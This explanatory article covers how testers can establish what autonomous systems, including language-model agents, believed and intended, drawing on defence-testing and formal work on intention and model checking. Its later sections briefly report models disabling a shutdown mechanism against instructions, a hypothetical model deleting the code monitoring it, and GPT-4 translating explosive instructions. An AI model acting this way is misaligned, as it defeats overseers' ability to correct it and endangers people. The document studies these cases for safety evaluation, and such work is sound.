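# Testing what a machine-learning system believed and intended, as distinct from what it did

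## What is being tested, and why outputs do not show it

Testing what a machine-learning system believed and intended means finding out what it took its situation to be and what it was trying to bring about. The question arises for any autonomous system, meaning one that chooses its actions without a person steering each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones, game-playing programs and language models with access to a command line. Such a system can act well by luck or do harm because it misread its surroundings. Defence test engineers, accident investigators and AI-safety researchers have worked on telling these cases apart.

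In an invented example, a delivery robot travelling along a pavement stops just short of a road crossing, and a van goes by. Three quite different robots could have stopped this way.

| Robot | What it took to be true | What it was trying to do | Repair | Same crossing, another day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | A van is coming (true) | Deliver the parcel without a collision | None | Waits for vans, crosses when the road is clear |
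| Lucky | The road is empty, but there is a hole in it (false: the "hole" is a shadow) | Deliver the parcel without a collision | Fix how it interprets camera images | With no shadow on the road, drives out in front of the van |
| Stalling | A van is coming (true) | Pile up hours without a collision, because training rewarded those hours | Change what training rewards | Stays put even when the road is empty |

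Someone who sees only the stop cannot tell these robots apart and would probably pass all of them. But the robots will behave differently at later crossings, and they need different repairs. Better image processing would fix the lucky robot, but it would only give the stalling robot a clearer view of the van without otherwise changing it.

A *belief* here is what a system takes to be true of its situation, as shown by how it represents that situation and acts on it. Using the word does not imply that the system is conscious. A system's *world model* is all the information it holds about itself and its surroundings and can use to make decisions. *Ground truth* is the actual state of the situation, which someone has to establish independently of the system, for instance with a second camera. An *intention* is the outcome or outcomes a system chose its action to bring about, as opposed to side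 effects, whether or not it foresaw them. For example, the sound robot blocks the pavement while it waits, but it did not stop in order to block the pavement. Philosophers and computer scientists have more precise definitions of intention, but this one is enough to distinguish the rows of the table.

### Perception, reasoning and selection

The lucky robot and the stalling robot go wrong at different points between camera and wheels. The standard way to divide up that path, at least in defence testing, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that runs research centres for the US government. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) splits a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection. Perception interprets the sensor input, for example as a dog about 12 metres away. Reasoning draws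 conclusions from that interpretation, such as where the dog will be in two seconds. Selection picks an action. The paper uses "select" instead of "decide" because a machine makes decisions at every stage, including whether a sensor reading indicates an object at all.

Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner (2012), in *Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation*, had already asked whether a poor performance came from a wrong perception, a wrong decision based on a valid perception, or a failure to carry the decision out. They also pointed out that testers have ground truth for perception but none for decision making, which is still true. For example, testers can use a second camera to check whether a van was coming, but whether the robot was right to wait depends on what the robot is for.

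Sparrow and colleagues applied the scheme to an accident then under federal investigation, in which a test vehicle that Uber was developing struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Early reports suggested that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action. Its perception may have failed, so that it classed the pedestrian as something harmless, like a plastic bag, or misjudged where the pedestrian was relative to the road. Its reasoning may have failed, so that it calculated that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it may have identified the hazard correctly and left the response to the human safety driver, because its designers had to allow for so many false alarms. Sparrow and colleagues stressed that all of this was speculation, since the investigation was still open. Each explanation leads to the same collision, so an investigator needs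 to know the vehicle's world model before, during and after the crash to tell them apart.

The stages are partly a convenience. Sparrow and colleagues concede in a footnote that some AI methods, and often people, do not divide cleanly into them. The scheme also does not separate failures of intention from failures of planning. They define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world was complete and correct. That definition covers both the stalling robot and a robot that aims to deliver its parcel but picks an absurd route. Both count as failures of selection, although the first robot needs a different objective and the second needs a better planner.

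### Incorrect and incomplete world models

A world model can cause a system to fail even if it contains no false beliefs. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an *incorrect* world model, which contradicts ground truth, from an *incomplete* one, which may be accurate on every point but lacks information the decision needs.

Their example is a vehicle deciding how to brake. Suppose its world model holds accurate live traction readings from the drive wheels and nothing else about the road. The vehicle may still brake badly on ice, because braking well there might require the temperature, the recent weather or a database of road surfaces. No improvement in perception, reasoning or selection can make up for information the system does not hold. The information can also be present but too coarse. The fact that it rained at some point in the past week is nearly useless, while knowing that it has been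 raining for half an hour would help.

The obvious check, comparing the system's beliefs with the facts, catches only incorrect models. A tester could confirm every belief the braking vehicle held and still not find the cause of the skid. To find it, the tester needs to already have a view of what information the decision required. The repair is different too, because supplying a missing kind of information may require a new sensor or radio link, not just better software.

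*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), the other IDA paper of that year, argues that a system's success generally depends on whether its internal model contains the right kind of information, at a resolution good enough for the mission, rather than on how detailed the model is or how closely it mirrors reality.

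### Why more output testing is not enough

Engineers call a test *black-box* when it uses only a system's inputs and outputs. This is adequate for simple systems such as an anti-lock brake, which compares an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, and Sparrow and colleagues see no new difficulty in testing one. But they argue that no amount of black-box testing can establish the dependability of systems that build rich world models and devise their own courses of action. If they are right, sending the robot to thousands of crossings might expose a lucky or stalling version, but it could not establish that the robot is dependable.

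The argument starts with a count. What the system does depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission and the actions open to it, and each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. This is the "state-space explosion". The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) runs through weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates, and puts the conditions and scenarios that a system may meet at billions to trillions of combinations. At one simulated test per second, a billion tests take about 32 years and a trillion about 32,000. (Running simulations in parallel cuts this down, but every new factor multiplies it again.)

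Testing a sample of combinations supports a conclusion about all of them only if the tester knows how the sample relates to the whole. Here, the tester would need to know how often each combination will occur in use. Sparrow and colleagues think this distribution is likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even when no adversary is trying to produce awkward situations.

A tester can't safely assume that if the robot behaves well in light rain and in heavy rain, it will also behave well in moderate rain, because very small changes in input can sharply change the output. The Department of Defense (2025), in a separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems, warns that standard test designs rely on this kind of interpolation between tested points and therefore tend to overestimate how predictable learned components are. Aircraft engineers know from physics that performance can change abruptly near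 Mach 1, but for most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur.

Testers cannot try every situation, do not know the distribution they would need to sample from, and cannot assume that behavior varies smoothly between the situations they have tested. This is a good argument that output tests are insufficient, but they are still worth running. The IDA paper calls for a great deal of simulation, with tools that search for trouble instead of sampling at random. The argument also partly applies to the paper's own remedy, which is to look inside the robot, because each look covers only one situation out of trillions. But looking inside can reveal why the robot acted as it did. Someone who learns that the lucky robot stopped for a shadow can predict what it will do at crossings where nobody has tested it.

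### The demand for instruments

Haugh and colleagues at IDA call the remedy *cognitive instrumentation*, which they define as any measurement of the internal states of the software modules that give a system its autonomy. They compare it to measuring temperature, pressure or torque in hardware.

Sparrow and colleagues describe what measuring perception would involve. The tester records what the sensors deliver to the perception module and how the world model changes as a result. The tester must also know what the world model should look like in that situation and which of its features matter for the later stages. This is hard because a machine's world model will typically be nothing like a person's, so someone has to translate it before comparing it with ground truth.

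Haugh and colleagues consider it promising to build systems that report their own reasons, but they argue that engineers would still need instruments to look inside the reporting system and verify it. They add that measurements alone are not an explanation. Many difficult steps lie between a list of the weights in layer 17 of a neural network and the conclusion that the network seems to recognise cats by their ears and coloration. A complete description of the internal state is generally too complex for anyone to understand, and too few measurements will not support an explanation.

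Seven years later, the demand was still largely unmet, at least in defence testing. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense calls cognitive instrumentation an "emerging solution", reports that resources for it are lacking, and acknowledges that it may not be enough to make AI components understandable.

### Why learning makes this harder

In a hand-written program, a tester can read the system's beliefs and goals directly because the programmer stores them in named variables. The delivery robot's software, for example, might have one variable called "van approaching" and another that holds the current goal. Engineers can use such variables to log an agent's beliefs and even prove things about its decisions.

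In a machine-learning system, nothing is labelled as a belief or a goal. A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network gives the right outputs on the training examples. The network processes each input in layers, and the numbers it computes in those layers are its *activations*. If a trained robot represents the van at all, it does so somewhere in those activations, possibly across a great many of them, and nobody has labelled which ones. Its aim is unlabelled too, because training rewards some outputs over others without anyone writing a goal into the network. According to Haugh and colleagues, an engineer could explain the behaviour of ordinary software by tracing the program's logic, whereas a learned component turns inputs into outputs in a way that looks more like a hunch, with no logic to trace.

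A network can learn the wrong belief and still produce the right outputs. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical car whose vision component triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. This car would stop correctly at most stop signs. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that learned to distinguish American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. If the test pictures had the same lighting difference as the training pictures, the systems would have had excellent scores.

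*Language-model agents* add a further difficulty. A language model is a network trained to continue text, and it becomes an agent when it acts in several steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. Roske and colleagues made testability depend on designers separating perception, decision making and execution, so that testers could examine each one. In a language-model agent, a single network typically handles perception, reasoning and action selection, with no designed boundaries between them. Many of these models do write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Unlike a driving network's activations, this text may state a belief and a goal in plain English. But the chain of thought is itself an output, and it may not match whatever produced the action.

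### From black box to white box

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) approached the problem from ethics. The doctrine permits some actions that have harmful effects, provided (among other conditions) that the agent does not intend the harm. They wanted software that could check whether a machine's action complies, which requires information about what the machine intended.

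Their example has two driving systems in the same situation, with the same available actions and the same utility function, that is, the same scores for how good each outcome is. Each has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them where it can. Only the other system's action complies with the doctrine. (The example is slightly odd. A system that likes killing dogs would presumably score dead dogs differently, so the shared utility function is perhaps best read as the tester's scoring of outcomes and not the system's own.)

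Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a system's intentions cannot be inferred from its utilities alone, because an intention also depends, at least, on the perceived probability of success. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but most rational people do not intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. The perceived probability is a belief, so a tester who is wrong about a system's beliefs is likely to be wrong about its intentions too.

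They place systems on a spectrum. At one end is the complete black box, which takes in percepts and puts out actions, and whose intentions nobody can verify. A tester could have it state its intention in words, but would have to trust that the report was honest. At the other end is the white box, where the tester can inspect what the system intends, believes and knows at any moment, so verification is possible at least in theory. Between the two they set a minimum, the "gray box requirement", under which the tester must be able to establish, at any point in time, what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. A classical planning program trivially meets the part about intentions, because someone gives it an explicit goal. A system that only maximises a reward does not, and they suggest adding explicit goal states to the design of such systems.

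Trained networks are hard to place on this spectrum because it does not separate access to a system's internals from the ability to understand them. A developer with full white box access to its own network can read every weight and activation and still be unable to identify an intention. An outsider who uses the same network through a website sees only its outputs. To meet the gray box requirement for a trained network, someone with access must also turn activations into statements about what the system believes and intends, and then show that those statements are true.

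## Stating what the system should have known, and what counts as intending

A claim about a system's beliefs or intentions can be tested only if it could turn out to be false. Nearly any behaviour fits some reading of the question "Did it understand the situation, and did it mean to do that?", so an investigator has to replace it with claims about particular facts, times and outcomes.

Suppose a driverless van is carrying an open load of boxes when something appears in the road ahead. The van brakes hard and some of the boxes fall off, but nobody gets hurt. The investigator wants to know whether the van took the thing to be a person, and whether it braked for that reason.

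### Which facts mattered, and how sure the van had to be

Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, counts information as relevant if the system would do worse at its goals without it. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down for people who want to cross, regardless of how many there are or what colour their shirts are. But the number becomes relevant if the car's goals include saving time and it could take a detour, because a large group takes longer to cross. So a tester has to write down the system's goals and available actions before listing the relevant facts.

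For each candidate fact, the tester can then ask whether a different action would have been right if the fact had been different. If so, the tester adds it to the list.

How sure the van had to be that it saw a person before braking depends on what is at stake. Suppose the tester values an unharmed pedestrian at 100 points, a spilled load at −5 and a delay at −1. If *p* is the probability that the thing is a person whom the van would otherwise hit, then braking, which spills the load and causes a delay, is worth 100*p* − 6 on average, and driving on is worth 0. Braking is therefore right whenever *p* is above 6%, so the van should drive on only if it is at least 94% sure that it would not hit a person.

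| Proposition | Would the right action change if it were false? | How sure the van had to be | Means of finding out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thing in the road is a person | Yes, it should drive on | Brake above 6% | Front camera |
| No lorry is close behind | Yes, gentler braking or steering round might be safer | Depends on how bad a rear collision would be | Rear camera, if fitted |
| The boxes are loose | Only in close cases, since the cut-off falls from 6% to 1% if they are strapped down | Rarely matters | None, unless the loader records it |
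| The person's coat is red | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Each proposition also needs a time, because a test that scored every belief at every moment would penalise errors that never affected a decision. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, gives a toy example in which a car is meant to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. It can turn safely if the other car is fast, but should drive straight on if the other car is slow. It cannot observe the other car's speed, so it goes by colour, since red cars are fast and blue ones slow. Its sensor swaps the two colours at a distance, so it first believes that a slow car is fast and concludes that it should turn. This error does no harm, because the car does not have to choose yet. One step later the sensor reads the colour correctly, and the car revises its belief and drives straight on.

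Rakow represents a belief as the set of situations that the system considers possible. The system is certain of a claim if the claim is true in all of those situations, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one. This is less precise than a probability, but it is often sufficient. For example, we could use a log to refute the claim that the van had ruled out the presence of a person when it passed the last safe braking point.

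The last column of the table matters because a system's own probabilities are sometimes the wrong standard. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) discuss a driver who has had several beers and sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who honestly believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings for patients with a certain heart condition. Their measure of blame lets the assessor use whatever probabilities seem appropriate, and for the doctor they would use the ones he should have had after reading the literature.

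The same questions apply to a language-model agent. Suppose one deletes a folder, thinking it holds temporary files, when it actually holds the only copy of a company's customer records. The agent needed to be nearly certain that nothing in the folder was irreplaceable, because the deletion was permanent, and it could have checked by listing the files. If it had been unable to check, its world model would have been incomplete through no failure of its reasoning, and the designers would have to supply the missing information.

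### Intention as the reason for an action

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention in a way that a tester can calculate. Their definition uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, which lets the tester work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Roughly, the agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

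To apply this, take the outcome that the action produced and suppose it was guaranteed anyway. If some alternative action would then have been at least as good by the agent's own expected utility, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the agent was acting to affect that outcome. In symbols, where *a* is the action taken, *a′* an alternative and *O* a set of outcomes, the condition is

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it).

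The set *O* must also be *minimal*, so that no smaller set inside it already meets the condition.

Assume the van's utilities match the tester's and the van is certain there is a person in the road. Braking then scores 100 − 5 − 1 = 94, and driving on scores 0.

| Guaranteed in advance | Score for driving on | At least 94? | Intended? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | No | |
| Pedestrian unharmed | 100 | Yes | Yes |
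| Load spilled | −5 | No | No |
| Delay | −1 | No | No |
| Pedestrian unharmed and load spilled | 95 | Yes | Not as a pair, because the pedestrian alone is enough |

The van braked to keep the pedestrian unharmed. If the pedestrian had been safe regardless, the van would have done better to drive on. The spill and the delay were side effects, because the van would still have had reason to brake if both had been guaranteed to happen anyway. The last row shows why the set has to be minimal: otherwise, any side effect could count as intended just because it was in the same set as the intended outcome.

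The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing one death at a time would therefore give the absurd result that he intended neither. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so by this definition he intended both.

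The answer also depends on which alternatives the tester compares. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that would pay him $1,000 and impress his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he took the job both for the money and to impress her. If the alternative was a job with the same pay that wouldn't impress her, he took it only to impress her. Both answers seem right, but to different questions, so a report about a system's intention should name the alternative.

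Now suppose the thing in the road was a plastic bag. The van's belief was false, but it was still certain it saw a person. The calculation uses the van's own probabilities, so every number in the table stays the same, and so does the van's intention. Braking lost 6 points and protected nobody. Nothing in this episode counts against the van's aims, so the fault to look for is in how it interprets images.

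### A version for learned systems

A trained network does not come with a list of its utilities and probabilities. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition to such systems and fixes a problem with it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's basic condition identifies which variables the agent was trying to affect. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies. They therefore count a particular outcome as intended only if it is also the best one possible for the agent. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommendation algorithm that scores points when a user keeps watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the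 algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome only in circumstances where, according to its own model of the world, its choice makes a difference, so the algorithm intends the watching that its recommendations cause and not the sleeping.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues then turn the definition into a behavioural test. The tester guarantees the outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the system responds optimally to every such change and departs from its usual behaviour only when it strictly gains. No real network fully meets these conditions, so the test can provide evidence of intent but can't prove it.

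They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game whose goal is to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

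They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

Another of their cases is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised them all along and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding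 harm. The added sentence was supposed to change only one outcome, but it may also have changed a belief or a goal.

The same problem arises in testing the van. A tester might put the pedestrian behind a strong barrier to guarantee their safety. If the van still brakes, it may have braked for some reason other than the pedestrian's safety, or it may not have recognised the barrier. A test of intention therefore needs a separate check that the system believed the pedestrian's safety was guaranteed.

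The simplest such check for a language model is to ask it. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat a model as believing a proposition if the model consistently affirms it when asked. They also test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should agree that blackbirds have wings. The models they tested varied in accuracy and coherence without a clear trend, although larger models did somewhat better.

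They acknowledge that question-answering is a limited test of belief. A model might answer correctly when asked and then fail to use that fact when it acts, and a driving network cannot answer questions at all. An investigator needs to find the belief that shaped the action, which takes more than asking questions.

Ward, Yang and colleagues also ran the intention test at scale, with multiple-choice questions. A model scored a point for choosing a helpful response and then switching to a different helpful one once the first outcome was guaranteed. The smallest models scored lowest and the largest came close to perfect. A weak model may fail to switch only because it has not understood the new information, so the scores probably reflect ability as much as aims.

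### Mistake, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation

Suppose now that the van does not brake and hits a person. A tester can use legal terms to distinguish several ways this could have happened. Their definitions vary, and those below are simplified.

| | Van's own estimate that it was a person | Estimate that the available evidence supported | What to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | 2% | 2% | Sensors, or the conditions in which it drives |
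| Negligence | 2% | 60% | How it gathers and uses evidence |
| Recklessness | 30% | 30% | How it weighs risk |
| Knowing violation | 99% | 99% | What it aims at, or which rules constrain it |

"Available" includes evidence that the van could easily have collected, such as by slowing down and taking another picture. An investigator can therefore tell a mistake from negligence by examining the situation, without looking inside the van, but needs the van's own estimate to tell negligence from recklessness. Negligence applies to statements too, and *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI honesty, calls for truthful systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods" in particular.

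Recklessness also tells the investigator something about the van's values. At 30%, a van with the tester's values would have scored braking at 24 and driving on at 0. If this van chooses by expected utility and drove on anyway, it must value an unharmed pedestrian at less than 20 points, not 100. (The alternative is that it does not weigh outcomes in this way at all.)

A knowing violation involves believing both that the harm would happen and that the action was not allowed. An agent can be right about what its action will do but wrong about whether it is allowed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI-safety site Alignment Forum, describes an apparent example. Models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. This looked like self-preservation. A closer investigation found that the models were confused about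 whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and they stopped disabling the mechanism once the prompt made the priority clear.

AI developers often use a simpler division. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call it *misalignment* when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a *mistake* when the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

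They make the division because the remedies differ. Testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well against mistakes, whereas a misaligned system is an adversary. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. Blocking destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that was trying to escape oversight will find a way round the block.

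The word "knowingly" is difficult because Shah and colleagues, as they say in a footnote, use it very broadly. It covers a model with an "instinctive" bias, and one that training has taught to believe honestly that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. Neither would count as a knowing violation in the ordinary sense. The division also has no obvious place for recklessness. The reckless van did not know that it would hit anyone, so its action counts as a mistake under this wording, even though better information would not have stopped it. An investigator who has to choose one of the two labels should also report the underlying estimates.

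### What the doctrine of double effect adds

By the causal definition, a van that assigns a 99% probability to hitting someone and drives on to save time does not intend to hit them. If the collision were guaranteed either way, the van would still drive on, because braking would only add a delay. The collision is therefore not its reason for driving on. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of result. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, and they count the car's destruction as a side effect. They note that law also has a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that were almost certain, so a finding of "not intended" under the causal definition does not rule out intent in law.

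The doctrine of double effect is a standard for judging such cases. Under the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set out, an action with some bad effects is permissible if it meets all of these conditions:

- the action is not forbidden in itself;
- its good effects outweigh its bad ones by a set margin;
- the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
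- the agent would rather not have had to act at all.

They leave the last condition out of their formal version because it is hard to compute. The van that braked and spilled its boxes passes, at least on the conditions they formalise. The van that drove on fails, because saving time does not outweigh a person's injury.

The condition about means explains a common reaction to the *trolley problem*, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one. People typically judge diverting the trolley less permissible in this variant, although the same number die.

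The causal definition can also detect means. Suppose the van's brakes have failed, and it stops by dumping a load of sand in front of its own wheels. If the sand were going to land there anyway, the van would stop without dumping it, and doing nothing would score the same 94. So this time the van intended the spill, as a means of protecting the pedestrian. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of the doctrine would then forbid the spill, because they count every effect with negative utility as bad, however small. Few people would agree that a van may not dump sand to save a life. The doctrine is still useful to a tester because it asks whether the harm was a means. A system that uses a harm as a means will look for ways to bring it about, while one that causes it as a side effect will usually accept a way to avoid it.

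### Whether these words fit machines

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to saying that a machine believes or intends anything. The usual defence is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The alternative for machines is the *design stance*, which means predicting a toaster's behaviour, for example, from what toasters are built to do. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously*, points out that the Go champion Lee Sedol could not predict the program AlphaGo's moves from its code when he played against it, so he had to ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do.

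Bridewell nevertheless criticizes how loosely AI researchers use these words. In people, intending involves skill, commitment to a plan, and awareness of what one is doing. Most people would hesitate to call a beginner's lucky bullseye at darts intentional, even if the beginner was aiming for it. The causal definition does not require skill. Saying "the van intended to protect the pedestrian" therefore implies less than saying the same of a human driver, and a tester should not assume that the van has the other features of human intention.

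Bridewell also recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that an action is intentional *under a description*, which helps with stating propositions. Someone who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee intended to reach for the book but not to knock over the cup, although it was one movement. Similarly, an agent may have intended to delete a folder of temporary files but not to destroy customer records. A question about whether an agent intended an action therefore can't be answered until someone specifies the description of the action.

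*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, answers doubts about whether machines have beliefs and desires by appealing to a test that goes back at least to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The best reason to accept that something exists, according to this test, is that our best scientific theories cannot do without it. We would therefore have good reason to accept that the van believed a bag was a person if describing it that way predicts when it will brake next and no simpler description does as well. David Chalmers (2025) calls the project of explaining AI systems through attitudes towards propositions, such as belief and desire, "propositional interpretability".

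This reply assumes that there is a stable belief to find. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a language model as initially uncommitted to any particular set of beliefs. The text it is given narrows the possibilities to the beliefs of some hypothetical author. Developers now train most models further to play a single assistant, but their beliefs may still be unstable. The Alignment Forum post suggests that a model may be "split-brained", meaning that it holds a belief at one point in the text but not at another, or that one circuit drives an action while another represents disapproval of it.

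One response is to make narrower claims. There may be no answer to whether the model believes the folder is disposable, but there may be one to whether, in a particular run, it took the folder to be disposable when it issued the delete command. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes a position close to the intentional stance and defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. If investigators find no such factor, they have learned that the model had no stable motivation of that kind, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the model. This response works well for prediction, but it does not settle which part of a divided model should count when someone asks what "the model" knew.

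The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the problem by judging AI systems against objective standards, without asking what they intended. This would suit a court, which could decide whether the van drove as carefully as it should have without examining its inner workings. The court would still need something like the table of relevant facts, because what counts as careful depends on what the van could have found out. But the standard would treat the negligent van and the reckless van alike, since both drove on when the evidence called for braking. Anyone repairing them would still need to know that one failed to notice the pedestrian and the other noticed but kept going.

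## Systems that record their beliefs: proofs about decisions and logs of perception

To tell the negligent van from the reckless one, we need to know the van's estimates, and some systems store their estimates in a form that people can read. Programmers have written agents whose beliefs and goals are entries in a list, which lets a computer prove facts about the agent's choices. Some driving systems continuously log the objects around them, and investigators have used these logs after crashes to find out how the car classified those objects.

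### Agents programmed with beliefs and goals

In the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) approach, an agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. The van with the loose boxes might have a plan with a single step, braking, that applies whenever its goal is to reach the depot and it believes a person is ahead.

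*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses such agents to make the decisions that a human pilot or operator would otherwise make, and conventional control software to run the motors. In its satellite and car systems, a translation layer between the two turns measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs, such as "a thruster is broken".

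Their simplest example is a robot that searches a collapsed building for a buried person. The building is a grid of squares, and the robot's goal is to reach a point where it can leave. Its program comes down to a few rules:

- Go to a square that you have not checked.
- If your sensors report a person there, record that you have found the person and send the position to a second robot, which lifts rubble.
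- If they report nobody, record the square as empty and go to another unchecked one.
- If you have recorded every square as empty, conclude that the whole area is empty.
- Leave once you have found the person or concluded that the area is empty.

The conditions in the robot's plans refer to the same list of beliefs that a tester would read, so the robot bases its choice on the beliefs the tester reads.

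Intentions are nearly as easy to read. The checking software counts the agent as intending something if it is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it. Under this BDI definition, a van that dumps sand in front of its own wheels to stop itself would intend the spill only if the programmer had made it a goal, whereas the causal definition counts the spill as intended because it is a means of stopping.

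### Checking every run

Dennis and colleagues verify their agents by *model checking*, which means checking whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system. Their tool works on the agent's actual code instead of a simplified description of it. They verify the search robot roughly as follows.

1. The tester goes through the code and lists every perception that could reach the agent. The search robot has only one that matters, which is whether it sees a person in its current square.
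2. Whenever the agent asks for its perceptions, the checker tries every possible answer. It follows one answer, then backtracks and follows the others.
3. The checker pursues each branch until the program ends or returns to a state that the checker has already explored.
4. It tests the property along every branch. One run that breaks the property is enough to refute it.

If the robot visits the squares of a three-by-three grid in a fixed order and looks once at each, only ten searches are possible. It either sees someone in one of the nine squares and stops, or never sees anyone. The checker needs no information about how likely each search is or whether anyone is really there.

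One of the properties that Dennis and colleagues proved for this robot is

□(**B** can leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area empty)).

The box means "at every moment", **B** means "the robot believes", the arrow means "if … then", and ∨ means "or". The property is that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It holds in the search where the robot sees someone in the fifth square, because the robot then believes it has found the person, and in the search where it sees nobody, because it has recorded all nine squares as empty. If a programmer had added a plan that let the robot leave when its battery ran low, the checker would have found a run that breaks the property.

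They also proved that if the lifting robot believes there is a person at some position, it will eventually either intend to free that person or believe that the person is free. One version of this robot keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is gone. Nobody can prove that this version will ever believe the person is free, because the sensors might never report it, but one can still prove that it will intend to free the person.

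The aim of these proofs is to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. A car that has no belief about the road ahead does not believe that accelerating is unsafe, so it could accelerate without breaking this rule. Dennis and colleagues prove that a cruise-control agent meets a stricter rule. It accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, so it cannot accelerate without that information.

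The checks are slow. Dennis and colleagues give no times for the search robot, but they do for a satellite that must take up a position in a formation. With no possibility of faults, the check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop. When any of three thrusters could break, a check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds. For a more demanding property, they allowed only one thruster to break, because the full version was too large to build in a reasonable time. This is the state-space explosion again, although here it affects only the agent's beliefs and not the whole world.

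The satellite results are also the best evidence that the method is worth the effort. The team had tested the satellite software in simulation and on physical hardware before they began model checking. The checker still found situations that the plans did not cover, such as a thruster breaking again after the agent had repaired it, and the programmers added plans for them.

### What the proof leaves to the sensors

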